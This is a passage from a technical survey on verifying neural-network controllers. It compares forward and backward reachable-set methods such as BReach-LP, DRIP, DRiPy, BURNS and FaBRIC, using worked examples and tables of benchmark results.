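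The paper's theorem on coverage is harder to apply. It assumes that the true preimage is a union of boxes, which is false even for the example network, whose preimage is two triangles. It also requires more than n/ξᴺ training points, where N is the number of inputs and ξ = 2⁻ᴰ for trees of depth D. For the lunar lander's eight inputs and the depth of 5 used in the experiments, that is more than a quadrillion points, but the experiments used 20,000. The reported coverage is therefore estimated from a separate random sample, as it is for PREMAP.

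In those experiments, RF-ProVe was faster than PREMAP and usually needed fewer pieces:

| Task | PREMAP: pieces | Coverage | Time (s) | RF-ProVe: pieces | Coverage | Wrong inputs | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 15 | 90.8% | 12.8 | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Cart and pole | 66 | 75.5% | 32.4 | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
| Lunar lander | 97 | 75.1% | 85.4 | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 |
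| Aircraft rejoining a formation | 1,002 | 78.7% | 656.5 | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

The second round of testing is essential because without it, about 3.5 percent of the inputs in the returned boxes were wrong on the lunar lander and formation tasks.

### Proved and statistical guarantees

These methods differ in whether they guarantee individual inputs, the overall share, or both:

| Method | Guarantee for the inputs it returns | Guarantee for the share |
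|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds with exact volumes | All reach the output set | Proved limit |
| PREMAP | All reach the output set | Sampled estimate |
| PREMAP2 | All reach the output set | Sampled estimate with a confidence interval |
| RF-ProVe | At least 99.5% of a box, with 99.9% confidence | Sampled estimate |
| CountingProVe | Returns no set of inputs | Limits that hold with high probability |
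| Random sampling | Covers only the inputs tested | Confidence interval |

If only the share matters and violations are not too rare, random sampling is usually the best choice. Preimage methods are worth the extra computation when an engineer needs to know which inputs are dangerous, or needs a limit that does not depend on chance. For instance, a controller that switches to a backup outside a set of approved inputs needs every input in that set to be safe. RF-ProVe's boxes do not meet this requirement, because the guarantee allows 0.5 percent to be wrong and the system might operate in that part for long periods.

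Statistical regions are safer to use when another method checks the result. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* uses random forests to train a network that marks the states from which a controller will keep a system safe. The forests predict regions where the marking is wrong, and the training program samples states from them. The program checks each state before using it, so a region that includes some correctly marked states only wastes time. Missing a region is more serious because training would leave the mistakes there uncorrected. A mixed-integer verifier checks the finished network over the whole domain, and the safety claim depends on that proof. On all the benchmarks, this approach reached a certified network sooner than training on violations found by local search.

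## Networks in a control loop: reachable sets over many steps

When a network steers a vehicle, each output changes the network's next input, so safety depends on a sequence of states. A neural feedback loop is a dynamical system in which a neural network sets the control input at each step. Some papers call it a neural feedback system or a neural network control system.

### The recursion in each direction

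Let f be the network and g(x, u) the state that follows x under the control input u. One step of the loop is the map F(x) = g(x, f(x)). Engineers usually have equations for g, whereas in the pendulum and taxiing examples above a network had learned it. From a set X of starting states, forward analysis computes

X₀ = X, Xₜ₊₁ = F(Xₜ),

and from an unsafe set U, backward analysis computes

P₀ = U, Pₜ₊₁ = {x ∈ D : F(x) ∈ Pₜ}.

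Pₜ contains the states that lead into U in exactly t steps. The system avoids U for T steps if none of X₀, …, X_T intersects U, or equivalently if X intersects none of P₀, …, P_T, provided it stays within the domain D.

The example network can steer a boat in a current. Let x1 be the boat's position along a line and x2 its position one step earlier. At each step the current carries the boat 0.5 to the right, and the controller pushes it left by half the network's output:

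next x1 = x1 + 0.5 − y/2, next x2 = x1.

Because y is the largest of 0, x1 + |x2| and 2x1, the next position is

0.5 + min(x1, (x1 − |x2|)/2, 0).

From the state (−0.6, 0), the boat moves to −0.1, then to 0.15, then to 0.5, where it stays.

### States that may reach a set and states that must

Now add a gust of wind that shifts the boat by up to 0.1 in either direction at each step. A state then has many possible successors, and "the states that lead to U" has two meanings. Akinwande and colleagues write next(x) for the set of possible successors and define, for a target set T,

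- the may-reach set, {x : next(x) ∩ T ≠ ∅}, from which some disturbance leads into T;
- the must-reach set, {x : next(x) ⊆ T}, from which every disturbance does.

For the boat and T = {x1 ≥ 0.4}, the may-reach set is the part of the square where x1 ≥ −0.2 and x1 ≥ |x2| − 0.4, with area 1.76. The must-reach set is the triangle x1 ≥ |x2|, with area 1. In this triangle both neurons are on and the controller brings the boat to 0.5, so no gust can push it below 0.4.

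If T is a hazard, a safety proof must exclude every state from which some gust could lead to T, so it needs the may-reach set or an over-approximation of it. If T is a goal, a proof of arrival can count only states from which every gust leads to T, so it needs the must-reach set or an under-approximation of it.

Using the must-reach set for a hazard can hide a danger. No state is certain to lead to {x1 ≥ 0.55}, because a gust to the left always leaves the boat at 0.4 or less. The must-reach set is therefore empty, even though a strong gust to the right carries the boat to 0.6 from anywhere in the triangle. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, the forerunner of Akinwande and colleagues' paper, defines backward sets only in the "must" sense and uses them for hazards too, so the boat would count as safe by its definition. However, the paper's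 optimisation problem lets the solver pick the disturbance, so it does enclose the may-reach set.

An imprecise model has the same effect as a disturbance. When a method replaces the controller or the equations of motion with lower and upper bounds, each state gains successors. This enlarges the may-reach set and shrinks the must-reach set, so both errors are conservative.

The term "backward reachable set" means different things in different papers. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, it contains every state that some admissible control input could drive into the target, regardless of what the network would do. The states that the trained network drives there form the much smaller "backprojection set". The larger set is useful when the controller is unknown or does not exist yet. Akinwande and colleagues use "backward reachable set" for the smaller set.

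### How errors accumulate

Most methods enclose each backward set in a box and use that box as the target for the step before. This adds error at every step. The smallest box around the boat's may-reach set for {x1 ≥ 0.4} is x1 ≥ −0.2, with any x2. Using that box as the new target gives x1 ≥ −0.8 for two steps, while the true bound is x1 ≥ −0.5.

The error arises because the box loses the link between the two coordinates. For example, from the state (−0.8, 0), the strongest gust moves the boat to −0.2, which is inside the box. From −0.2 the boat could reach 0.4 if its previous position had been near 0. But its previous position was −0.8, so the controller pushes harder and the boat gets no further than 0.1.

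Putting both steps into one optimisation problem keeps this link. The solver searches for the smallest x1 such that two consecutive steps end in the target, and draws a box only around the final answer. For the boat, it returns −0.5. Researchers call this symbolic analysis, and the version with a box at every step concrete analysis.

Symbolic analysis takes more computation because each extra step adds another copy of the controller and the equations of motion. The time to solve a mixed-integer program can grow exponentially with the number of copies. Rober and colleagues therefore also tried a hybrid that runs a symbolic computation after every third concrete step. The hybrid's boxes were tighter than the purely concrete ones, though they still loosened over time.

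### Affine bounds on the controller, then linear programs

Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, avoid running the network in reverse. For a system with linear equations of motion, they find the states that lead to a target in three stages:

1. they ignore the network and use linear programs to enclose the states that any permitted control input could drive into the target;
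2. they compute linear lower and upper bounds on the network's output over this box, using a forward verifier;
3. they solve two linear programs for each state variable, to find its smallest and largest values when the control input lies between those bounds and the next state lies in the target.

Suppose there are rocks to the boat's left, at x1 ≤ −0.4. The network's output lies between 0 and 2, so the strongest permitted push and the worst gust move the boat 0.6 to the left. The first stage therefore finds that the boat can be in the rocks after one step only if it starts at x1 ≤ 0.2. On this box, linear relaxation gives y ≤ 0.75x1 + 1.5, so the next position is at least 0.625x1 − 0.35. This lower bound is at most −0.4 when x1 ≤ −0.08, which tightens the first stage's limit of 0.2, though the true limit is −0.6.

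BReach-LP repeats the three stages for each time step, producing a box each time. ReBReach-LP adds a second pass, which requires each state to pass through all the later boxes under the controller's bounds and end in the target. Rober and colleagues compared the two over five steps of the double integrator. With BReach-LP, the last box's excess area was 21.96 times the area of the smallest box around the true set. ReBReach-LP reduced this to 2.74 times but took about two and a half times as long to compute.

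Some over-approximation remains no matter how finely the method splits the sets, because the linear programs cannot exclude sequences of states that pass through all the enclosing boxes but not through the true sets inside them.

The earlier example of a robot that passes above or below an obstacle shows when backward analysis is worth this effort. The state is the robot's position in the plane, the obstacle is the square [−1, 1]², and the robot starts in a square of side 1 centred at (−5, 0). Forward analysis took 0.5 seconds for nine steps and failed to prove safety, because its convex sets covered the obstacle. BReach-LP took 2.35 seconds and succeeded.

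The forward failure is hard to fix by splitting the starting square into smaller cells. This helps only if all the trajectories from each cell go the same way, which Rober and colleagues point out would require a cut exactly along the learned decision boundary. The backward sets do not depend on the starting square, and they stay close to the obstacle because the controller steers away from it. When Rober and colleagues trained a faulty controller that steered towards the obstacle from some positions, the backward sets reached the starting square, and the method correctly gave no proof of safety.

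The longer paper by Rober and colleagues extends the approach to nonlinear equations of motion. It replaces each nonlinear function with piecewise linear lower and upper bounds and encodes the network exactly in a mixed-integer program. In a nonlinear version of the robot, where the network outputs a speed and a heading, the backward sets again did not overlap the starting square, so the robot was safe for nine steps. But the sets extended far to the right of the obstacle, where a robot should already have passed it.

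The cause was how the network represented angles. Headings ran from 0 to 2π, and both endpoints point right. The correct heading was near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near 2π just below it. A continuous network has to pass through every value in between, including π, which points left, back into the obstacle. With headings from −π to π, the same fault would have appeared to the left of the obstacle, and the system would have been unsafe from the starting square. Forward analysis of the original network from that square could not have revealed the fault, because it would not have reached the faulty region.

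The longer paper also describes a faster way to split the box. The method samples random states, checks which ones reach the target, and splits the parts of the box farthest from the ones that do, because parts near them belong in the enclosure anyway. For a linear model of a quadrotor with six state variables, this reduced the time for a safety proof from 1,365 seconds to 28 seconds. A uniform grid needed 15,625 parts.

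The quadrotor proof needed only one backward step. Every state that could reach the obstacle in one step was already inside it, so a trajectory that starts outside cannot enter it in any number of steps, as long as it stays in the domain.

### DRIP: shrinking the domain repeatedly

The bounds on the controller are loose because the method computes them over a large box that doesn't depend on the controller. *DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) tightens them by using the result of each round as the domain for the next. For the boat and the rocks, the first round gives x1 ≤ −0.08. Computing the linear bounds again on this smaller box lowers the limit to −0.25, and further rounds give −0.35 and −0.41. Each round changes an upper limit of b to 0.6b − 0.2, so the limits converge to −0.5.

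The fourth round completes the proof that the boat can never reach the rocks from open water, in any number of steps. Every state that could hit the rocks in one step now has x1 ≤ −0.41, so it is already on the rocks. The first round could not prove this because its limit of −0.08 lies well outside the rocks.

DRIP narrows only the set of states, so each round is an ordinary run of a forward verifier. INVPROP also narrows the hidden neurons' ranges.

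DRIP also replaces boxes with polytopes. Suppose one side of the target is the condition a·x′ ≤ b on the next state x′. A forward verifier can bound a·x′ from below by a linear function m·x + n of the current state x, so every state that reaches the target satisfies m·x + n ≤ b. Each side of the target gives one side of the new polytope this way, without solving a linear program or choosing directions.

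Everett and colleagues compute bounds over a polytope instead of the box around it by writing each state as a weighted average of the polytope's corners. The weights become the network's inputs, and an extra linear layer at the front turns them back into a state.

On the double integrator, the combination reduced the final error by a factor of 371 compared with BReach-LP and took a similar time, about 0.3 seconds. Much of the gain depended on polytopes, since repeated shrinking with boxes stopped helping after five rounds.

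Everett and colleagues then used DRIP on the linear version of the robot. They divided the obstacle into four cells, and after 15 rounds the one-step backward set lay inside the obstacle. This proved the robot safe from every starting position in the domain outside the obstacle, whereas the earlier proof covered one starting square for nine steps.

Each round adds as many sides to the polytope as the target has, and the result becomes the target for the next time step, so the number of sides can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The number of corners can grow even faster, especially with many state variables. Occasionally enclosing the polytope in a simpler shape would limit this growth but bring back some of the error. Everett and colleagues did not need to do this for their two systems.

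### Exact sets with hybrid zonotopes

For linear equations of motion and a ReLU controller, the exact backward set is a finite union of polytopes, which is hard to store and search. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, represent it compactly as a hybrid zonotope. This is a zonotope in which some coefficients can only be −1 or 1, and the coefficients must satisfy a list of linear equations. Each choice of values for the two-valued coefficients gives one convex piece, so k such coefficients can represent up to 2ᵏ pieces.

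The graph of a ReLU consists of two line segments, and a binary coefficient selects between them. The method combines the neurons layer by layer to describe every pair (x, u) in which u is the network's output for the state x. The next state is a linear function of this pair. Requiring the next state to lie in the target adds more equations, and dropping u then gives the exact backward set without inverting the network.

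Each neuron adds four ordinary coefficients, one two-valued coefficient and three equations per time step, so the description grows linearly with both the number of neurons and the number of steps. For the boat without gusts, ten steps need 20 two-valued coefficients, which can represent about a million pieces.

The hard part is checking whether the set intersects the starting states, which requires solving a mixed-integer linear program and can take exponential time. If the program has no solution for any number of steps up to T, the system is safe for T steps. If it has a solution, the system is unsafe, so the check produces no false alarms.

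The approach also covers bounded disturbances, as well as control limits, which it writes as two extra ReLU layers. *Hybrid Zonotope Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (2024) extends it to nonlinear equations of motion, but the method then has to enclose the equations too, and the result is no longer exact.

### Outer sets for nonlinear systems

DRIP relies on linear equations of motion, but Akinwande and colleagues adapt its repeated shrinking to nonlinear ones in an algorithm called DRiPy. To enclose each nonlinear function, DRiPy divides the function's domain into simplices (triangles, in two dimensions) whose corners form a grid, and computes a lower and an upper value at each corner. Above each simplex, the convex hull of the lower and upper values at its corners contains the function's graph.

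A mixed-integer program combines these enclosures with the controller and the disturbance, and finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable. The resulting box becomes the new domain, on which the enclosures are tighter. DRiPy stops when a round shrinks the box's volume by less than 1 percent, or after ten rounds. Unlike the method of Rober and colleagues, it does not require limits on the control input to be known in advance.

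Akinwande and colleagues tested it on three standard problems: TORA, a cart driven by a rotating weight, with four state variables; a unicycle model of a car, also with four; and the attitude control of a rigid aircraft, with six. They computed backward sets over five steps, with all the steps in one optimisation problem. HyBReach-MILP, the comparison method, is the nonlinear method of Rober and colleagues. These are the volumes and times for the medium-sized controllers:

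| System | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy, one round | DRiPy, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 0.139 (1 s) | 0.157 (3 s) | 0.041 (5 s) |
| Unicycle | 1,700 (4,981 s) | 151 (55 s) | 42 (125 s) |
| Attitude control | 373,000 (1,903 s) | 25,700 (91 s) | 125 (1,060 s) |

DRiPy's final sets were over 40 times smaller than HyBReach-MILP's on the unicycle and over 2,900 times smaller on attitude control, for all three controller sizes and in less time. On TORA, its sets were about 3.4 times smaller but took longer to compute.

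The largest ratio is due as much to the loose baseline as to DRiPy. For attitude control, HyBReach-MILP's enclosure covered 63 percent of the stated domain, which has a volume of about 593,000. Its solver often reached the limit of 900 seconds per call, and the reported bound was then the one it had proved so far. HyBReach-MILP also used a coarser approximation of the dynamics on this problem, because it timed out otherwise. With more time, its sets would probably have been smaller. Repeated shrinking alone accounts for a factor of about 200, since DRiPy with one round gave a volume of 25,700.

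### Inner sets for nonlinear systems

To prove that a system reaches a goal, *BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026) uses mixed-integer programs to under-approximate the backward reachable sets of nonlinear systems. The first version of the paper (2025) describes the procedure. The algorithm draws random states from the domain until one reaches the goal in the required number of steps. It then finds the nearest state that might miss the goal. Every closer state is certain to reach the goal, and together these states form the largest such ball around the sampled state. Distance is measured by the largest difference in any coordinate, so the ball is a cube. Many such cubes together cover more of the backward set.

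For the boat and the goal {x1 ≥ 0.4}, if the algorithm samples the state (0.6, 0), the nearest states that might miss the goal lie just beyond the corners (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.3), so it returns the box [0.3, 0.9] × [−0.3, 0.3]. This box has area 0.36, while the true must-reach set has area 1.

If the solver stops early, the nearest failing state it has found may not be the nearest one that exists, so a ball of that radius could include failures. A sound result must instead use the solver's proved lower bound on the distance as the radius.

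The test in *BURNS* was a robot in the plane with a nonlinear model, a small controller and seven steps. Because the goal can be reached at different times, a starting set passes if the union of the balls for all steps contains it. This table gives the estimated share of the true backward set that the balls covered:

| Balls per step | One step back | Seven steps back | All steps together | Time (min) |
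|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 34% | 59% | 3.1 |
| 15 | 85% | 64% | 88% | 8.5 |
| 25 | 96% | 80% | 94% | 13.2 |

The algorithm proved that one of two candidate starting squares always leads to the goal when it used 15 or 25 balls per step, but not when it used five. The seventh step took more than half of the total time in every run, which limits how far back the method can go.

Akinwande and colleagues start from an outer set instead. They look for a large box inside it and use forward analysis to check that every state in the box ends in the goal. They propose three ways to find the box:

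- SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre, by a separate factor for each coordinate, until the forward check succeeds.
- CRISP samples states in the outer set, keeps those that reach the goal, and takes the largest box inside their convex hull.
- CLEAN uses the samples that miss the goal, and takes the largest box that contains none of them.

If a box from CRISP or CLEAN fails the forward check, it becomes the new outer set and the search repeats. Both methods use samples only to choose a candidate box, so the proof comes from the forward check. CRISP can produce poor candidates when the backward set has a hole or a deep notch, because the convex hull covers the gap. CLEAN handles such shapes better but must solve a mixed-integer program that grows with the number of failing samples.

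The boat's outer box for the goal is [−0.2, 1] × [−1, 1], with its centre at (0.4, 0). SHARP's box must have the same centre, so the largest it can find is [0.2, 0.6] × [−0.2, 0.2], with area 0.16. Without that constraint, the largest box in the must-reach triangle is [0.5, 1] × [−0.5, 0.5], with area 0.5.

CRISP would not necessarily find this box. To keep the optimisation simple, Akinwande and colleagues maximise the sum of the box's side lengths instead of its volume. In the triangle, the box with the largest sum is a sliver along the right-hand edge with almost no area. Maximising the volume would avoid this but require a slower kind of optimisation.

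They compared the three methods with their own implementation of BURNS, again over five steps. The table shows volumes and times for the medium-sized controllers:

| System | Volume of the goal | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 0.16 | 0.00064 (33 s) | 0.000019 (7 s) | 0.00038 (9 s) | 0.0000024 (7 s) |
| Unicycle | 1 | zero volume (1,524 s) | 0.0059 (126 s) | 0.034 (117 s) | 0.015 (36 s) |
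| Attitude control | 1 | failed | 0.00013 (18,528 s) | 0.00067 (5,724 s) | 0.00045 (14,280 s) |

BURNS did better than CRISP on TORA, where its set was 1.7 times larger for the small and medium controllers and 1.2 times larger for the large one, although it took about four times as long. On the unicycle, it returned sets with no volume. On attitude control, it had trouble finding a starting state, even with up to 50 million samples, because the states that reach the goal fill a tiny part of the six-dimensional domain. The newer methods sample from the outer set, which is much smaller than the domain.

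CRISP gave the largest set in most of the harder tests, and CLEAN gave the largest for the large unicycle controller. But all the inner sets are small compared with the goals. CRISP's set for attitude control has less than a thousandth of the goal's volume and took more than an hour and a half to compute. The comparison gives no coverage ratios, so it does not show how much of the true must-reach sets these boxes contain.

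Akinwande and colleagues describe BURNS as the only earlier tool for inner sets of nonlinear systems. However, Zhang, Winn and colleagues also computed such sets in *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability* (2025). They used unions of constrained zonotopes and aimed to construct control sequences that reach a goal.

### Every guarantee rests on the model

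All these proofs apply only to the equations of motion that the analyst supplies. If the real vehicle behaves differently, or a gust exceeds the assumed limit, the vehicle's actual next state may lie outside the computed set. The analyst can allow for known modelling errors by adding them to the disturbance, but this enlarges the outer sets and shrinks the inner ones.

The linear robot is a strong simplification because its controller sets the horizontal and vertical velocity directly, which lets the robot reverse direction from one step to the next. DRIP's proof for every starting position applies to a real robot only if a lower-level controller can follow such commands closely enough.

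The models also describe the system only at discrete time steps. In one step, the linear robot could move from (−1.3, 0.5) to (−0.5, 1.3). Both positions are outside the obstacle, but the straight path between them cuts across its corner. Enlarging the obstacle by the distance the robot can travel in one step keeps the safety check from missing such collisions.

The domain D is another assumption, because the backward sets leave out any trajectory that leaves D and returns. For the unicycle problem, Akinwande and colleagues list a domain with speeds between −1 and 1 but a starting speed of about 1.5. This may be only a misprint. If the experiments did use those values, no backward set could have contained a starting state, and the check against the hazard would have succeeded for any controller.

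## Using both directions to prove safety or find violations

When a forward bound overlaps the unsafe set, the verifier has no verdict yet, but it does know which inputs still matter. In the example, every input whose upper bound is below 1.5 is safe, and only the rest need more work. Bounds are usually tighter on this smaller set, so a verifier can alternate between the two directions:

1. It encloses the image of the current input set. If the enclosure misses U, the network is safe.
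2. Otherwise, it carries the output constraint back to enclose the inputs that could be responsible. If there are none, the network is safe.
3. It runs the network on some of the remaining inputs and reports a violation if one of them gives an unsafe output.
4. It goes back to step 1 with the remaining inputs, after splitting them if step 2 no longer removes any.

Step 2 removes only inputs that are provably safe, so if the remaining inputs are also proved safe, the whole original set is safe. The verifier reports a violation only after running the network on the input and confirming that the output is unsafe, so loose bounds can't cause a false alarm.

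### The procedure on two input sets

Take the example network on the input set [−1, 0.25] × [−1, 1]. Both neurons receive values between −2 and 1.25, and linear relaxation gives

y ≤ (10x1 + 20)/13,

which is at most 1.731. This is above 1.5, so the first forward pass is inconclusive. For the backward step, an unsafe input must satisfy (10x1 + 20)/13 ≥ 1.5, so x1 ≥ −0.05. On the remaining box, [−0.05, 0.25] × [−1, 1], the neurons receive values between −1.05 and 1.25. The new bound is about 1.087x1 + 1.141, which is at most 1.413, so the network is safe on the whole set. Its true maximum there is 1.25.

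The backward step is just as simple with more inputs. Suppose the forward pass gives the bound y ≤ p1x1 + … + pnxn + q. To find a new limit for one input, the verifier sets every other input to the end of its range that makes its term largest, then solves for the remaining one. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a single constraint, this gives the smallest box that contains every point not yet ruled out.

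Now take the input set [0, 0.6] × [−1, 1]. The forward bound is 1.969 and the backward step leaves x1 ≥ 0.219. Further rounds raise this limit towards 0.467 but never remove the whole set, because it contains real violations. The lower bound y ≥ x1 + x2 is at least 1.5 on the triangle with corners (0.5, 1), (0.6, 0.9) and (0.6, 1), so every input in that triangle is unsafe. Running the network at (0.6, 1) confirms this with an output of 1.6. The bound y ≥ x1 − x2 gives the mirror-image triangle at the bottom of the input set.

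The backward step also helps a verifier that searches by testing random inputs. The two triangles fill 0.83 percent of the original set but 3.75 percent of the part with x1 ≥ 0.467. A hundred random tests would miss both triangles 43 percent of the time if drawn from the original set, and about 2 percent of the time if drawn from the smaller part.

For input sets of the form [−1, b] × [−1, 1], where b is between 0 and 1, the lower limit on x1 converges to (2 − b)/3. This is greater than b exactly when the set is safe, which is when b < 0.5. The procedure can therefore prove that any safe set of this form is safe without splitting it, though it needs more rounds as b approaches 0.5. In general, the limits can converge while harmless inputs remain, and the verifier then has to split the set.

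### Alternating inside a deep network

The examples keep only a box of inputs between rounds. A verifier can also keep ranges for the hidden neurons, as INVPROP does when it uses output constraints to prove robustness. *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers* (Wu, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) presents vegas, a tool that alternates full forward and backward passes in this way. The paper applies vegas to Decima, a neural network that decides which job a computing cluster should run next. Decima passes messages between related tasks, and writing out these steps gives a network of more than 100 layers. Forward bounds can become exponentially looser with depth, so a single forward pass often can't prove the property.

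Wu and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two hidden layers and two outputs, where the second output should always be larger. The forward bounds are too loose to prove this. The backward pass starts from the assumption that the first output is at least as large as the second, and computes the values each hidden neuron would then need. One neuron in the first hidden layer would need a value of −1.5 or less, but its lower bound from the forward pass is −0.1. The assumption is therefore impossible, which proves the property without splitting any neuron into cases.

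vegas solves up to two linear programs for each neuron in a backward pass. It can solve those within a layer in parallel, but later methods avoid general-purpose solvers. When Zhou and colleagues put the commercial solver Gurobi into their verifier and stopped it after ten iterations, each round took 2.47 seconds. Their own procedure took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU and was about as accurate.

Unsafe sets often consist of several parts, such as one for each wrong label. DeepSRGR, introduced in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020), checks the parts one at a time. Once it has ruled out "cat", it can assume that the right label scores higher than "cat" while it checks "fox", which leaves fewer cases to exclude. It returns "unknown" if it reaches its stopping condition before ruling out a part. vegas can instead check several of Decima's tasks together.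 Decima scores every task with the same small network, so one enclosure can cover all the tasks' internal representations.

Decima should also be strategy-proof, meaning users cannot get their jobs done sooner by misdescribing them. Using vegas, Wu and colleagues proved this property for many of the cases they tested and found violations in others.

### Violating inputs from exact star sets

An exact star set makes a separate search for violations unnecessary. Its coefficients are the network's inputs, so adding the unsafe output condition to its constraints leaves exactly the inputs that produce unsafe outputs in the star set's piece of the image.

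On [0, 0.6] × [−1, 1], exact analysis of the example produces three stars:

| Neurons | Output | Constraint added for U | Inputs that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| both on | 2α1 | 2α1 ≥ 1.5 | none, since α1 ≤ 0.6 |
| only the first on | α1 + α2 | α1 + α2 ≥ 1.5 | the upper triangle |
| only the second on | α1 − α2 | α1 − α2 ≥ 1.5 | the lower triangle |

The two triangles are the complete set of violations. The verifier must compute every star to find them all. If one example is enough, Reachable Polyhedral Marching can stop at the first region with a violation.

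Approximate stars don't have this property. They have extra coefficients for the outputs of unstable neurons, and some combinations of coefficients match no real input. In the example, the approximate star includes (0.3, 0) among the suspects because its triangles allow a total output of 1.6 there, although the true output is 0.6. When an approximate star touches U, the *NNV* tool therefore simulates the system from random inputs and reports "unsafe" only if one of them leads to a violation.

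The tool's developers tested this on a cruise controller, a ReLU network that keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. In the test, the leading car brakes hard, and for the next five seconds the gap in metres must be at least 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed in metres per second. With linear equations of motion, the system was safe if the leading car started at 29 to 30 metres per second, but unsafe if it started below 27. For these lower speeds, exact stars can return every starting state that leads to a violation.

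The developers then added a small friction term to the linear equations on which they had trained the controller. They simulated 1,000 random starting states for each case and now found violations at every speed they tested, including 29 to 30 metres per second.

### Meeting in the middle of a long run

In a control loop, errors grow with every step, whether the computation goes forward from the starting set or backward from the target. Akinwande and colleagues' FaBRIC strategy shortens both computations by dividing a run of T steps into F forward steps from the starting set and B backward steps from the target.

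To prove that the system reaches its goal, the verifier encloses the states after F steps and checks that this enclosure lies inside an inner set for the goal. To prove that the system avoids a hazard, the verifier checks that none of the forward enclosures touches the hazard and that the last one touches none of the outer backward sets.

The boat from the earlier example shows how to combine the two directions. Suppose there are no gusts, the boat starts with x1 between −0.6 and −0.5 and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1, and its goal is x1 ≥ 0.4. The forward computation shows that after two steps, x1 lies between 0.15 and 0.25 and x2 between −0.1 and 0. The backward computation shows that x1 reaches 0.5 in one step from any state with x1 ≥ |x2|. Every state within the forward bounds satisfies this condition, so the boat always reaches its goal on the third step.

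Akinwande and colleagues chose mostly forward steps, because a backward step usually takes more computation. They used 15 forward and 5 backward steps for TORA, 47 and 3 for the unicycle, and 8 and 2 for attitude control. This table gives times in seconds for the largest controllers:

| System | Forward analysis alone | FaBRIC: goal | FaBRIC: hazard | FaBRIC: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 25.6 |
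| Unicycle | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 793 |
| Attitude control | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 14,841 |

For the unicycle, FaBRIC was 7.6 times faster on the goal and 7.2 times faster on the hazard. However, one forward run can check both properties, while FaBRIC needs a separate backward run for each. It is fairer to compare total time for both properties, and by that measure FaBRIC was 3.7 times faster for this controller and about 2.2 times faster for the two smaller ones. The totals may slightly understate its advantage, since an implementation could compute the forward steps once and use them for both properties.

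Much of the time saved by replacing only 3 of 50 steps probably comes from shortening the final optimisation problem. Akinwande and colleagues analyse several forward steps in one problem, and the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Removing the last three steps reduced FaBRIC's final problem from ten steps to seven.

TORA is easy enough that forward analysis finishes in seconds, so the backward runs only add work. On attitude control, the hazard check was 1.7 times faster than forward analysis because it needs only an outer set. The goal check was about 1.5 times slower because finding an inner set requires repeated forward checks of candidate boxes. FaBRIC took about twice as long as forward analysis to check both properties.

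Akinwande and colleagues fix F and B in advance and leave choosing the best division to future work. FaBRIC computes the forward and backward sets only once each. If the sets overlap and the result is inconclusive, a verifier could restrict both to the overlap and recompute them, as in the alternating procedure for a single network.

### When the direction changes the question

FaBRIC can switch direction partway because the controller is fixed. *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* (Mitchell, 2007) showed that the two directions are not always interchangeable when the control inputs are still to be chosen. Exact forward and backward sets give the same verdict on whether the system is safe for every possible input. But for checking whether some input keeps the system safe, the only construction that always works is the backward set of states from which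 every input leads into the hazard within the time limit.

Mitchell illustrates this with a vehicle that moves right at speed 1 while its driver chooses a vertical speed between −1 and 1. The vehicle starts at a horizontal position between 0 and 2, and the hazard lies between 5 and 7. Suppose first that the starting heights run from −4 to 4 and the hazard's heights from −2 to 2. Every start is safe, because the driver can steer away from height 0 and be at least 3 units from it when the vehicle reaches horizontal position 5.

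The corresponding forward set contains the states that, for every way of steering, the vehicle can reach from some start. That start can differ for each way of steering. The set includes the point at position 5 and height 0, because the vehicle drifts at most 3 units on the way, so for any steering there is a starting height from which it arrives exactly there. The forward set therefore touches the hazard, but this is a false alarm because safety depends on what the driver can do from a given start.

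If the starting heights run from −2 to 2 and the hazard from −4 to 4, a vehicle at position 2 and height 0 can't avoid a collision. But no single point in the hazard is reachable under every way of steering, so the forward set doesn't intersect the hazard, which wrongly suggests that the vehicle is safe. The backward set gives the correct answer in both cases.

A trained network removes this choice because it determines the control input in every state. Only disturbances can still vary, and a safety proof must cover all of them, so either direction works in principle. The distinction matters again when an engineer designs a controller or asks whether a backup controller could still prevent a crash.

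Mitchell also found that backward sets are more sensitive to numerical error. Many well-behaved systems are contracting, meaning that nearby states move closer together over time. Errors therefore shrink when computing forward and grow by the same factor when computing backward. For a model of an electronic circuit that halves a signal's frequency, Mitchell estimated that a backward error could grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ or more within a short simulation. Reversing the equations and running a forward algorithm doesn't help, because the backward set itself is sensitive to error.

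The boat is an extreme example of this. Without gusts, it moves to exactly x1 = 0.5 from every state in the triangle x1 ≥ |x2|, and never beyond 0.5. The preimage of {x1 ≥ 0.5} is therefore the whole triangle, a quarter of the domain, while the preimage of {x1 ≥ 0.501} is empty. If an over-approximation enlarges the second target by 0.001, the computed preimage grows from no states to a quarter of the domain. The result is still sound, but it could easily cause a false alarm.

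### Retraining on violating regions

Engineers can use the violations they find to correct the network. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* does this for its network V, which marks a state as safe when V(x) ≤ 0. Every marked state must obey the safety rule, and the controller must always take a marked state to another marked state. If both conditions hold, a system that starts in a marked state stays safe indefinitely. The states that break either condition form a preimage, and training aims to make it empty.

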